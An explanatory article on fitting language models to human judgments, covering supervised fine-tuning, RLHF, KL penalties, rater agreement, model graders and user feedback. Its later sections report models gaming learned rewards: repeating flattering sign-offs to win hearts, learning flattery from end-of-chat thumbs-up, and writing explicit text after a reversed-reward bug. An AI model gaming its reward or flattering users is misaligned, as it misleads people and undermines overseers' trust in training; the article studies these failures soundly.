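# Training language models on human judgments with supervised learning

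## What it means to train on human judgments

Training on human judgments is a way to fit a language model to tasks where people can tell whether a text succeeds but nobody can write a formula for success, such as summarising or writing a poem or a tactful letter. A person reads the model's output and judges it with a score, a thumbs up or down, a choice between two texts or a written criticism. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turns these judgments into a reward that the model learns to increase by trial and error. A second family of methods turns them into examples for ordinary supervised learning, in which the model learns to produce a given target from an input.

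An example from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) shows why people train models on human judgments. Several models summarised a Reddit post, and people scored the summaries from 1 to 7. In the post, a woman with two jobs says she forgot to give one boss her schedule from the other job, so she has no shifts with that boss this week. She asks how to redeem herself. A model trained only to imitate summaries by Reddit users wrongly described her as "scheduled for the wrong week", and its summary scored 3. A model of the same size with further training on human judgments correctly described the missing shifts and included her question about making amends, and its summary scored 5.

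Most readers would pick the second summary at once, but would find it much harder to write down the rule behind their choice. The raters also scored accuracy, coherence and coverage separately, and the "wrong week" summary received 5, 7 and 3. The post's bare title, used as a summary, received 7, 7 and 3 but a lower overall score of 2. Any formula that adds up the three ratings with positive weights therefore ranks this pair in the wrong order. One pair of scores could be noise, but the study's instructions to raters list six qualities in rough order of importance and state that there are no "hard and fast rules" for trading one off against another. Raters were supposed to learn to make these trade-offs through practice. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, makes the same point with two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish. Unlike the question of who is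 president, the question of which poem is better has no comparable right answer.

### What supervised fine-tuning maximises

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Generating a reply means drawing a token, appending it and repeating. The probability of a whole text *y* in reply to a prompt *x* is therefore a product:

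$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), *T* for the number of tokens in the text, *y*ₜ for its *t*-th token and *y*₍<ₜ₎ for the tokens before that one. A three-token reply with token probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09. Over hundreds of tokens the product becomes nearly zero, so practitioners use its logarithm, which is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities.

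Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of an existing model to raise the probability of given target texts. In the classic version the targets are demonstrations, meaning texts that people wrote to show how the task is done. For a dataset *D* of prompts and targets, SFT looks for the parameters that maximise the log-likelihood:

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

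Putting a minus sign in front turns this into a loss to minimise, which is the form given in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Developers use the same loss in pretraining, the long first stage on general text. Lambert explains that the main change is the data, though developers also usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to answer questions rather than predict them.

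No term in the formula measures quality. Quality comes in only through the choice of target texts.

### Four summaries of one post

As a toy example, suppose the post about the boss had only four possible summaries. Summary A is vague (she messed up and does not know what to do). B gives the wrong week. C describes the events correctly but leaves out the question, and D is complete.

| Summary | Model's probability of writing it | Chance that a reader rates it good | Product |
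|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.050 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.090 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.090 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.275 |

Readers differ, so even D does not please everyone. If the model writes many summaries and a reader rates each one, 27.5% get a good rating.

Now suppose that the model owes these probabilities to SFT, because half of the demonstrations looked like A, 30% like B, 15% like C and 5% like D. Then it has imitated its teachers perfectly. Its average loss per demonstration, using natural logarithms, is

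$$-(0.50\ln 0.50 + 0.30\ln 0.30 + 0.15\ln 0.15 + 0.05\ln 0.05) \approx 1.142$$

and no other set of probabilities gives a lower value. Compare a model that writes the four summaries with probabilities 0.20, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.15. Readers would rate 45.5% of its output good, yet its loss on the same demonstrations is about 1.418. Further SFT on those demonstrations would push the better model back towards the worse one.

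### Why imitation and quality come apart

Stiennon and colleagues trace the mismatch to several causes, one of which is the loss itself. At each position, the loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the token the demonstrator wrote. If the next word in a demonstration is "boss", one model might give "boss" a probability of 0.4, "manager" 0.59 and "sister" 0.01, while another gives "boss" 0.4, "manager" 0.01 and "sister" 0.59. Both incur a loss of −ln 0.4, about 0.92, although the first will almost always write "boss" or a synonym and the second will wrongly write "sister" more often than not.

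With enough demonstrations the difference does show up, since some writers use "manager" and hardly anyone uses "sister". But a model of limited size has to make some errors, and the loss weighs them by how often demonstrators used each word, not by how much a wrong word harms the reader.

Weak demonstrations are also a problem, because SFT raises their probability along with that of good ones. The same study found this problem in a standard dataset of news summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail. Its raters tended to prefer an article's first three sentences to the human-written reference summary. This surprised the researchers, so they checked a sample of 143 comparisons. In 20 of these, the raters had preferred the opening sentences by three points or more. Of those 20 references, 13 left out a key point of the article and 10 contained information that the article did not. This is likely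 because the references were "highlights" from the news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline. A model that fits such targets well will have a low loss, but it will learn to add facts that its source lacks.

During training, the model continues text that people wrote, but in use it continues its own text, including any mistakes. An early mistake can lead to a context unlike anything in the demonstrations.

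A demonstration gives the model a complete target but no information about which of its own drafts are bad, or how bad. A score or a choice provides some of that information, but no better text to copy. Written criticism lies in between, since it can describe what a better text would contain. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians that shares its main title with Lambert's book, add the practical argument that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and that qualities such as tone or creativity have no single correct response to demonstrate. In the toy example, a reader who could never have written D can still prefer it to A.

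### RLHF in three steps

RLHF made human judgments a standard part of training language models. OpenAI established the method's usual form with its InstructGPT model in 2022.

1. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on demonstrations, so that it gives passable answers to begin with.
2. People compare pairs of outputs for the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The reward model is typically a language model whose final layer has given way to one that outputs a single number. The difference between two outputs' numbers fixes the predicted chance that a person prefers one to the other. A difference of zero means 50%, and a difference of one means about 73%.
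3. The fine-tuned model answers a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Then the cycle repeats with new answers from the adjusted model.

According to Lambert, SFT trains the model token by token towards one specific response. RLHF works on the response as a whole and also teaches the model which kinds of response to avoid, which imitation cannot do. Stiennon and colleagues gave one reward for each complete summary and none for the intermediate steps.

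The reward model is the weak point because it is trained on a limited number of comparisons over a fairly narrow range of texts, so it can give a high score to bad writing that falls far outside that range. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the trained model moves away from where it started. They usually measure this change as the KL divergence between the trained model and a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model.

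### KL divergence

In words: take the texts that the trained model writes, work out for each how many times more probable it is under the trained model than under the reference model, and average the logarithm of that ratio. With π for the trained model and π_ref for the reference model, the formula is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

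The result is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. Nobody can sum over every possible text, so in practice one samples texts from the trained model and averages the log ratios. With four summaries the sum is easy. Moving from the original probabilities to 0.20, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.15 gives

$$0.20\ln\tfrac{0.20}{0.50} + 0.30\ln\tfrac{0.30}{0.30} + 0.35\ln\tfrac{0.35}{0.15} + 0.15\ln\tfrac{0.15}{0.05} \approx 0.278$$

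A model that always writes D is much further away, at ln(1/0.05), or about 3.0.

RLHF maximises the expected reward minus β times this divergence, where the developer chooses β. If the reward is the chance of a good rating and β is 0.05, the original model scores 0.275, the shifted one 0.441 and the one that always writes D 0.750, so the model that always writes D scores highest. With β at 0.5, the scores are 0.275, 0.316 and −0.598, and the shifted model scores highest.

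Always writing D looks ideal here only because the table gives the true chances. In real training, the 0.9 would be a reward model's estimate, and it would have the least evidence behind it because the reference model rarely produces D. Stiennon and colleagues give this as one reason for their penalty. Their other reason is to keep the model from collapsing onto a single kind of output.

KL divergence is not a true distance, because swapping the two models changes the result. The divergence from the original model to one that only writes D is infinite, since A, B and C now have probability zero. Lambert shows that minimising the SFT loss amounts to minimising the divergence in this swapped direction, from the distribution of target texts to the model. In the toy example, that divergence is exactly the gap between the two losses above, 1.418 − 1.142 = 0.276. (It is close to 0.278 because the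 two directions give nearly the same result when the shift is modest.) SFT therefore heavily penalises a model for giving any target text a low probability. This is the formal basis for the complaint about weak demonstrations, since the model must give each of them a share of its probability.

### Judgments as training data

The supervised alternative to RLHF puts human judgments into the training data, which is a natural place for them if quality enters SFT only through the data. A judgment can determine which texts enter the training set, how an example is labelled, or what the target text is. The training step remains supervised learning on a finished set of examples.

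There are four main ways to train on human judgments with supervised learning. In filtered fine-tuning, people or a reward model rate the model's outputs, and SFT continues on only the good ones. Conditional training uses both good and bad outputs, each labeled with its judgment, and the model is later prompted for text with the good label. In refinement, the model rewrites its output in response to a written criticism, and the rewrite becomes the target for SFT. The fourth way uses preference pairs, which are two outputs for the same prompt with the better one marked. Its best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on these pairs with a classification loss and no separate reward model.

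The line between supervised learning on human judgments and RLHF depends partly on naming. Lambert calls filtered fine-tuning with a reward model "rejection sampling" and describes it as the most basic RLHF technique. DPO has the same goal as RLHF, a high reward at a limited KL divergence, but uses fewer components. According to Lambert, developers of modern models trained with RLHF always fine-tune them on instructions and example answers first, then apply some mixture of the other methods.

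## Deciding whether a task suits human judgments

Collecting human judgments takes money and reading time, so developers should first check whether a task needs them. A task suits the approach when it passes four tests.

1. No program can check the answer. When a program can run the code or look up the right number, its verdict costs less than a person's and contains fewer mistakes.
2. People can judge an output faster or better than they can write one. If they cannot, the same hours would go further on demonstrations.
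3. Raters can see the faults that matter. If they miss a fault, a flawed text gets the same approval as a sound one, and training makes both more likely.
4. The model already produces some good outputs, because raters can only choose among the texts in front of them.

The starting model matters because raters can only pick out a good output if the model produces one. In the toy example, the model wrote the complete summary D 5% of the time. The chance that at least one of eight draws is D is therefore 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%, and with 64 draws it rises to 96%. A model that writes D once in 10,000 attempts has only a 0.6% chance of producing it in 64 draws, and raters would spend nearly all their time on bad text. Developers usually fix this by fine-tuning the model on demonstrations before collecting judgments.

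### Applying the tests

Stiennon and colleagues expected their methods to work for any task where people can compare samples, including dialogue, translation and question answering. The table applies the first three tests to these and some other tasks. It leaves out the fourth, which depends mostly on the model.

| Task | Can a program check it? | Is judging easier than writing? | Can raters see the faults? |
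|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising a short post | No | Yes | Yes, if they read the post |
| Everyday dialogue | No | Yes | Mostly, but they may need to look up facts |
| Translation | Only roughly, against a reference translation | Yes | Only if they know both languages |
| Answering questions from sources | Only in part | Yes | Yes, if they open the sources |
| Style and tone | No | Yes | Yes, but tastes differ |
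| Mathematics with a known answer | Yes | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Long technical work | Rarely | Sometimes | Often not |

Many of these cases depend on who the raters are and what information they have. A rater who reads only English can tell whether a translation into English flows, but will give high marks to a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning. The guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset of human preferences, address this. Raters may use a search engine to check facts, and those working on general, science or coding tasks skip prompts that require fluency in another language.

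Answers to questions are easier to judge when they cite sources. A rater who knows nothing about a subject can still open the cited page and check whether it supports the answer. However, the rater may not notice that the page is unreliable or that a better source contradicts it.

Style easily meets the criteria for a task that suits human judgments, but the resulting data reflects the raters' own taste. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project on preference data for reward models, concludes that some preferences are ill-defined or differ between people even when raters follow a careful protocol.

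Math problems with known answers fail the first test because a program can check the final number. People may still be useful for the separate task of judging whether the explanation is clear.

It is harder to decide whether long technical work suits human judgments. For *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, experts in each occupation compared pieces of work without knowing who had produced them, and each comparison took over an hour on average. At that rate, a dataset as large as the one Stiennon and colleagues collected would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work.

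Even patient raters can miss faults. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, gave 416 raters 3,957 questions that resemble the work of overseeing AI systems, such as spotting deception or an unsafe plan. Groups of three raters, voting without AI help, were right 62.5% of the time. If developers trained a model on such verdicts, more than a third of the labels would be wrong. The researchers chose tasks that were hard for models and recruited raters from an online platform, so specialists might do much better on ordinary tasks.

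### Ratings of 2,500 news summaries

For years, summarisation seemed to have an automatic check in ROUGE, a family of metrics that count how many words or short word sequences from a human-written reference summary also appear in the generated one. Developers also used ROUGE as a reward for reinforcement learning.

In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) compared ROUGE with existing human ratings of 2,500 summaries. The summaries covered 500 CNN and Daily Mail news articles, each with four machine summaries and one reference summary. Five crowd workers had rated each summary from −1 to 1. The rank correlation between ROUGE and the average rating was below 0.3, where 1 would mean that both ranked the summaries in the same order and 0 would mean no relation.

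The researchers called a summary good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and it ranked in the top two for its article. Only about 40% of the summaries classified as good using ROUGE met this standard.

They then trained a reward model on the ratings, using the article and the summary as input but no reference summary. Its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.505, and 56% of its picks were good. This is a clear improvement, though the model was still wrong about the other 44%.

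To test whether better rewards led to better summaries, Böhm and colleagues trained a summariser that selects and rephrases sentences, once with ROUGE as the reward and once with the learned reward. Three people rated the summaries of 20 articles on a scale from 1 to 3. Summaries from the model trained with the learned reward averaged 2.20, against 1.75 for those from the ROUGE-trained model. They were rated higher for 75% of the articles and lower for 15%, even though their ROUGE scores were lower.

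A second system, which only extracted sentences, averaged 2.52 on 30 articles, compared with 2.27 for the better of two rival systems. That comparison is harder to interpret because the researchers also gave their system a small bonus for choosing an article's opening sentences.

Both evaluations are small. Böhm and colleagues contrast their 2,500 ratings with the 287,000 pairs of articles and summaries that leading systems needed. But the rephrasing part of their first system also came from ordinary supervised training, so in that system the ratings supplemented demonstrations rather than replacing them. The system still made factual errors. One article reported that the boxer Pacquiao had promised to be on time after his rival Mayweather was late, and the summary attributed the promise to Mayweather.

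### 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries

A year later, Stiennon and colleagues tested human judgments on a much larger scale. They avoided training on news because copying an article's first three sentences scored higher than the reference summary, with an average of 6.23 out of 7 compared with 5.54. A study can show little about the value of human judgments when such a simple rule works so well.

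The researchers instead used 123,169 Reddit posts, each with a summary of 24 to 48 tokens written by the post's author. Roughly two thirds of the posts were about relationships. They fine-tuned models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters on these summaries, then applied RLHF using 64,832 human comparisons, each between two summaries.

The main measure was how often raters preferred a model's summary to the one by the post's author. Raters preferred the summaries of the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. They preferred the larger feedback model's summaries about 65% of the time, even after an adjustment for their greater length.

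Raters also scored summaries individually, and they had a high bar for a perfect 7 out of 7:

| Source of the summary | Share with a perfect overall score |
|---|---|
| 6.7-billion-parameter model with human feedback | 45% |
| 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model | 20% |
| Author of the Reddit post | 23% |

The supervised model's summaries were already excellent 20% of the time. Raters therefore had good examples to prefer, and the task passed the fourth test.

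The models also learned to penalize some factual errors. When the researchers swapped people's roles in a reference summary, as in the error about the boxers, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time.

The benefit extended to news articles. Without any training on news summaries, the larger feedback model scored almost as well as a model of the same size trained on the CNN and Daily Mail references, and its summaries were about half as long. It clearly beat the models trained only to imitate Reddit summaries. Nearly matching a model that imitates the news references is a modest achievement, because those references were weak targets. Still, the result suggests that the raters' standards applied beyond relationship advice.

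The study also shows that ROUGE predicts human preferences less accurately as models improve. When raters compared two summaries from supervised models, ROUGE gave the higher score to the one they preferred about 57% of the time. For two summaries from the feedback model, the rate fell to about 50%, no better than chance. This is probably because weak summaries often leave out a post's main words, while better ones include them and differ in ways that word counts don't capture.

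The supervised model's log probability, which SFT maximises, did no better. It agreed with raters at most 50% of the time on the feedback model's summaries, while the reward models agreed with them 62% of the time. Once summaries are fairly good, a higher probability under the supervised model no longer helps identify the better one.

These results do not settle how best to train on judgments. Stiennon and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which for the larger model took the equivalent of one graphics processor running for about 320 days. The comparisons took thousands of hours of paid work, while the supervised models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written for free. The researchers had no baseline in which people spent the same hours writing excellent summaries, because it would have cost too much. The gap between 61% and 43% shows that human judgments are valuable, but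 not that they beat equally expensive demonstrations. Nor does it show whether supervised training on the same judgments would have worked as well.

### When a model can do the judging

In 2020, developers needed people for reliable judgments. Many now use a model grader, a language model that scores or compares texts. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert links the change to the arrival of GPT-4-class models, since earlier ones such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo were not reliable enough. Model graders are cheaper and much faster than people.

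Humans and models also make different mistakes when they judge text. Lambert describes human judgments as noisy but low in bias, and model judgments as low in noise but high in bias. Noise tends to average out. If three raters each have a 70% chance of picking the better text and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 78% of the time. Asking one model grader three times helps less, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. A model trained on the grader's verdicts will then learn the grader's biases.

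For short texts on everyday subjects, AI graders can come close to people. Liu, Shi and Sun report that AI feedback can match human feedback on summarisation and dialogue. *RLTHF* (2025) supports this for summaries but not for dialogue. Its experiments trained models with DPO on labels from either people or GPT-4o. On Reddit summaries, the win rate was 59.2% with GPT-4o's labels and 60.2% with human ones. On dialogue, it was 49.2% with GPT-4o's labels and 55.7% with human ones.

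Automatic graders also do well when experts can break quality into specific points to check. *MKA* (2026) compares an automatic grader with human specialists on professional tasks. The scoring guides listed objective requirements, such as computed values and required fields, and the grader differed from the human majority on only 3.8% of them. For such tasks, people may be more useful writing the scoring guide than judging every output.

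Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had five models mark university and school physics work. Rank correlations with human markers were above 0.6 for structured questions and above 0.83 for plots, but near zero for essays, even when the models were given marked examples. The researchers caution that unreliable human marks limit what such comparisons can show. If markers cannot agree on an essay, their marks would also make poor training data.

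Long texts are also harder to grade. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested language models as graders on documents that averaged more than 9,000 tokens. Their average accuracy against expert judgments was 56%. Giving the graders a reference answer raised accuracy from 55% to 82% when the task was to check the final answer in a long piece of reasoning. When the task was to judge the quality of insight in medical reviews, accuracy was about 50%, roughly chance.

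A grader can give a high score to a response that covers a lot but says little about the user's problem. In one example from a June 2026 study, a user asked how to simulate an electric field when the orientation of a molecule was uncertain. The response ran to about 12,000 tokens but spent only a few sentences on that problem. The grader gave it 9.26, while people gave it 5.87. Newer graders may do better.

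The evidence on creative writing is mixed. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), 14 general-purpose models averaged only 53.9% agreement with human preferences between pieces of writing, while the best reward model reached 81.8%. Newer general-purpose models that Chen and colleagues tested on a sample from the same benchmark still averaged only 58%. *LitBench* (2025), by contrast, reports that the strongest general-purpose models come close to models trained specifically to judge stories. However, LitBench treats Reddit upvotes as a sign of quality, and the tastes of a large crowd may be easier to predict.

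Model graders may also favour text written by models. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people found little difference in quality between stories by humans and by models, but the model grader preferred the model-written ones. Its scores differed significantly from the human scores on all 11 dimensions of creativity. Filtering training data with such a grader could reinforce the habits that a developer wants to remove. Developers therefore still have good reason to collect human judgments for fiction and style, even if they use them only to train a reward model.

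People and models can also share the labelling. In the Skywork-Reward-V2 experiments, models labelling under human guidance agreed best with trusted labels. People without AI help did worse, especially on objective questions where a model with tools could check the facts. The RLTHF method used human labels for 6 to 7% of the data, chosen to correct the AI labels, and led to higher win rates than using human labels for all the data. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes a related method that predicts which mix of human and AI labels will produce the best reward model, but the paper does not test whether the gains carry over to DPO or reinforcement learning.

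Help from a model can make human judgments less useful. In the study by Shi and colleagues, raters without help were right on 36.7% of the questions that Anthropic's Sonnet model got wrong, compared with 20.6% for raters who saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet. The study did not isolate the effect of the help, but the difference suggests that raters should form their own view before they see a model's.

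A developer can test a grader on the task at hand by having it and two people judge the same pairs of texts. A natural benchmark is how often the two people agree with each other. In GDPval, the automatic grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. A small trial could easily miss this five-point gap, because with 200 pairs each percentage has a standard error of more than three points. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error is about one and a half points.

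## Collecting the judgments

### Whose outputs to show

Judgments are most useful when they concern texts like those the model currently writes. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 in an early RLHF experiment, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Raters judged either outputs from the original model only or new outputs throughout training. On summaries, the model trained with judgments of new outputs won about two thirds of direct comparisons with the other model. On story continuations in a cheerful or vivid style, using new outputs made no difference. The style tasks needed only about 5,000 judgments, while the summaries used 60,000.

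Old judgments lose value as a product changes. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a Meta model that plays characters in chats. A reward model trained on comparisons up to November 2024 matched raters' choices on 62% of pairs in the December batch. A newer reward model also trained on that batch reached 74%.

A constant supply of fresh outputs is hard to manage, however. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) explains that labels had to come back within about 30 minutes, and that drops in rating quality often went unnoticed until training was over. The researchers concluded that it would be better to collect a large batch of labels, train on it and then sample outputs for the next batch from the new model.

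Stiennon and colleagues did this a year later. They had no systematic plan for their batches, which mixed summaries by Reddit users, supervised models and models already trained on feedback.

The selection of prompts and pairs also matters. Nie and colleagues removed near-duplicate prompts and capped each character's share of the conversations at 3%. They also filtered pairs by differences in length and number of emojis, so that the reward model would not learn to score responses by these surface features.

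### Forms of judgment

| Form | Cost to the rater | Information | Training routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Read one text | Whether it is good enough | Filtered fine-tuning, conditional training |
| Score from 1 to 7 | Read one text and apply a steady standard | How good it is | The same, plus preference pairs from two scores |
| Pair | Read two texts | Which is better | DPO, or a reward model that filters new outputs |
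| Ranking of four | Read four texts and order them | Which is better in each of six pairs | The same as for a pair |
| Written criticism | Read one text and describe its faults | What is wrong and perhaps how to fix it | Refinement |
| Edit | Read one text and rewrite it | A better text | SFT on the edit, or a preference pair with the original |

Ziegler and colleagues stopped using scores from 1 to 10 after early trials, although a score seems to be the most informative of the quick judgments. Good raters used the scale differently from one another, and their standards shifted as the model changed. When most scores were around 7 and 8, careless raters could also pass the quality checks by following a simple strategy.

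Annotators can compare two summaries without sharing a common scale, but the comparison does not show how good either one is. As Liu, Shi and Sun explain, pairs reveal only differences in reward. Rewards of 1 and 2 predict the same choices as rewards of 101 and 102. If both summaries are bad, one still wins, and SFT on the winners would train the model on bad text. A developer can turn scores into pairs, or into yes-or-no labels with a cutoff, but cannot recover a score from a pair.

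Stiennon and colleagues had raters compare summaries on a nine-point scale that recorded both which summary they preferred and how confident they were. Before reading the original post, raters wrote down what they took each summary to mean. This exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post.

Reading the source takes time, so Ziegler and colleagues showed raters four candidates at once and asked them to pick the best. That choice yields three pairwise comparisons, and a full ranking yields six. However, six comparisons from one rater are worth less than six independent judgments, because one misreading of the source can affect them all.

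Criticisms and edits take more work, but raters may find it easier to agree on them. If one summary leaves out a key event and the other confuses two names, two people may disagree about which is worse but can still agree that both faults are real. Ziegler and colleagues therefore suggested asking raters to describe problems or correct them, and researchers have since collected thousands of written criticisms of Reddit summaries. At Meta, raters rewrote a reply when both candidates broke character.

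### What the instructions say

The raters in the study by Stiennon and colleagues used this rubric, paraphrased here, to score summaries from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Score of 1 | Score of 4 | Score of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Makes no sense | Errors or confusing phrases make it a bit hard to follow | Completely clear |
| Accuracy | Entirely wrong or invented | Has a substantial claim that the post lacks or contradicts | Nothing false or misleading |
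| Coverage | Nothing relevant to the post | Lacks at least one important piece of information | Everything important |
| Overall quality | Terrible | Acceptable, but with much room for improvement | Excellent |

Even a tiny unsupported claim limits the accuracy score to 5, which is what the "wrong week" summary received. A firm rule like this helps raters score consistently.

A gap in the instructions to raters can affect what the model learns. Ziegler and colleagues told raters to penalise information that was not in the source, but said nothing about copying. Copied sentences are quick to check for and usually true, so raters could work fast by choosing copied text. The trained model then copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles.

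Raters preferred these summaries to the human-written references for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. The researchers preferred the references, which they found accurate and better at conveying the overall message. Copying did improve accuracy, however. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model, 26 from the copying model were accurate, compared with 8 from a model trained on the references.

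### How many raters should see each item

Suppose that 20% of a model's outputs are good and that a rater is wrong 20% of the time, whether the output is good or bad. Of 1,000 outputs, 200 are good. One rater approves 160 of them, but also 160 of the 800 bad ones. A developer can instead keep only outputs that several raters approve independently:

| Approvals required | Good outputs kept | Bad outputs kept | Share of all outputs kept | Share of kept outputs that are good |
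|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 160 | 32% | 50% |
| 2 | 128 | 32 | 16% | 80% |
| 3 | 102 | 6 | 11% | 94% |

If *p* is the share of good outputs, *e* the error rate and *k* the number of approvals, the share of kept outputs that are good is

$$\frac{p(1-e)^k}{p(1-e)^k+(1-p)e^k}$$

Each approval multiplies the odds that an output is good by (1 − *e*)/*e*, which is 4 here, so the odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1 after one approval, 4:1 after two and 16:1 after three. Requiring more approvals also takes more judgments. Even if later raters see only what earlier ones approved, each kept output takes about 3 judgments with one approval, 8 with two and 14 with three.

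The calculation fails when raters share a bias. Suppose 80 of the 800 bad outputs have a fault that every rater overlooks, and each rater wrongly approves one in nine of the other 720. One rater still approves 160 bad outputs, as before. Requiring two approvals leaves 89 bad outputs, and requiring three leaves 81, because the 80 always pass. Good outputs make up 50% of the approved set with one approval, 59% with two and 56% with three. The third approval lowers the share slightly because it removes about 26 good outputs and only 8 bad ones. Ziegler and colleagues used the majority vote of three raters to compare their models, and the vote still favored copied text.

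Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison to cover more texts. On items with enough labels, a majority vote of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the raters' mistakes were fully independent, agreement should have reached about 78%, so they do not seem to have shared a strong bias that the researchers lacked. This comparison cannot detect a bias common to both groups.

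One label per comparison can be enough to train a reward model. Nie and colleagues had three raters judge which of two replies was more engaging. They trained one reward model on one rater's label, chosen at random, for each pair, and another only on pairs where all three raters agreed. Both reached 71% accuracy on a test set of unanimous pairs, up from 67% before training. On a test set with one label per pair, accuracy rose by at most about one point, because noise in the labels hid the improvement. They conclude that evaluation requires several raters even when training doesn't, but caution that factual tasks may need stricter labels.

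A reward model can average out random mistakes. In the example above, raters approve 80% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones, and a reward model can learn this difference from one label per output. Extra approvals are more useful in filtered fine-tuning, where the model is trained to imitate each wrongly approved text.

### Monitoring the raters

After the problems with copied sentences, Stiennon and colleagues worked much more closely with their raters. The researchers compared many summaries themselves before writing the instructions. New raters went through paid training, where they sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on. Raters discussed hard cases in a shared chat room, and researchers held office hours.

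Each rater also got 10 to 20% of their comparisons from a shared pool, so the researchers could measure agreement between raters. Most batches included comparisons between the supervised model's summaries and the references. If raters had begun to favour one side more often, their standards would probably have shifted, but the rate at which they favoured each side stayed roughly constant.

On summaries from one supervised model, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%, ±4 points). Across the whole training set, raters and researchers agreed 73% of the time on average, from about 65% for the weakest raters on the hardest comparisons to 85% for the best raters on the easiest. Researchers agreed with each other about 95% of the time when they discussed a comparison.

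The 2019 figures are harder to interpret. Two raters chose the same Reddit summary out of four 46% of the time, and two researchers did so 61% of the time; chance would give 25%. For agreement between a rater and a researcher, the paper's table gives 38% but its main text gives 46%. If 38% is right, raters agreed with each other more than with the researchers, as would happen if the raters were using the same shortcut.

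Some raters do not read the text. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinion on Reddit, reports that agreement between paid annotators fell to 0.746 and 0.710 in two batches, below the expected 0.80. The researchers found several prolific workers who labelled at random or by a fixed rule. After they removed these workers' labels and had the posts labelled again, agreement rose to 0.866 and 0.908. The workers had passed the usual entry requirements, including an approval rate of at least 98% on earlier tasks.

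Removing raters simply because they disagree is less helpful. Stiennon and colleagues found that excluding raters with lower agreement did not improve their reward model. Their raters had already passed training, so their remaining disagreements were probably honest.

Raters can also warn developers about problems in training. In one run by Ziegler and colleagues, a bug reversed the reward. Raters had been told to score sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write it. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They suggested giving every rater a way to stop the run.

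### Feedback from real users

A chatbot's users can judge its answers without being paid. A thumbs up or down is a yes-or-no judgment, so it suits filtered fine-tuning and conditional training. It rarely gives a preference pair, because users usually see only one answer.

Few users react, and those who do are not typical. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's assistant received a heart. The hearts clustered in friendly conversation and personal writing, and often came at the end of a chat. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts. They counted every message without one as a negative example, although a user who didn't react to a message may still have liked it.

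Across ten versions of the assistant, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts, though the reward model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. Training with a high weight on this reward increased hearts by 28%, but optimizing too heavily for it could make the assistant repeat sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

Nie and colleagues found similar problems with thumbs-up ratings. Users tended to reward the final answer rather than the clarifying question that made it possible, so a model trained on their ratings favored long answers over clarifying questions. Many users also gave ratings at the end of a chat, where polite goodbyes are common, which can teach a model to flatter. The researchers therefore relied mainly on trained raters and used thumbs-up ratings only to help rank candidate outputs for SFT.

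Users' replies contain more information, but developers must first identify which ones are judgments. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a model first checks whether a reply is a clear verdict on the result, then scores the answer 0, 20, 80 or 100. Silence, sarcasm and thanks for the effort do not count as clear verdicts.

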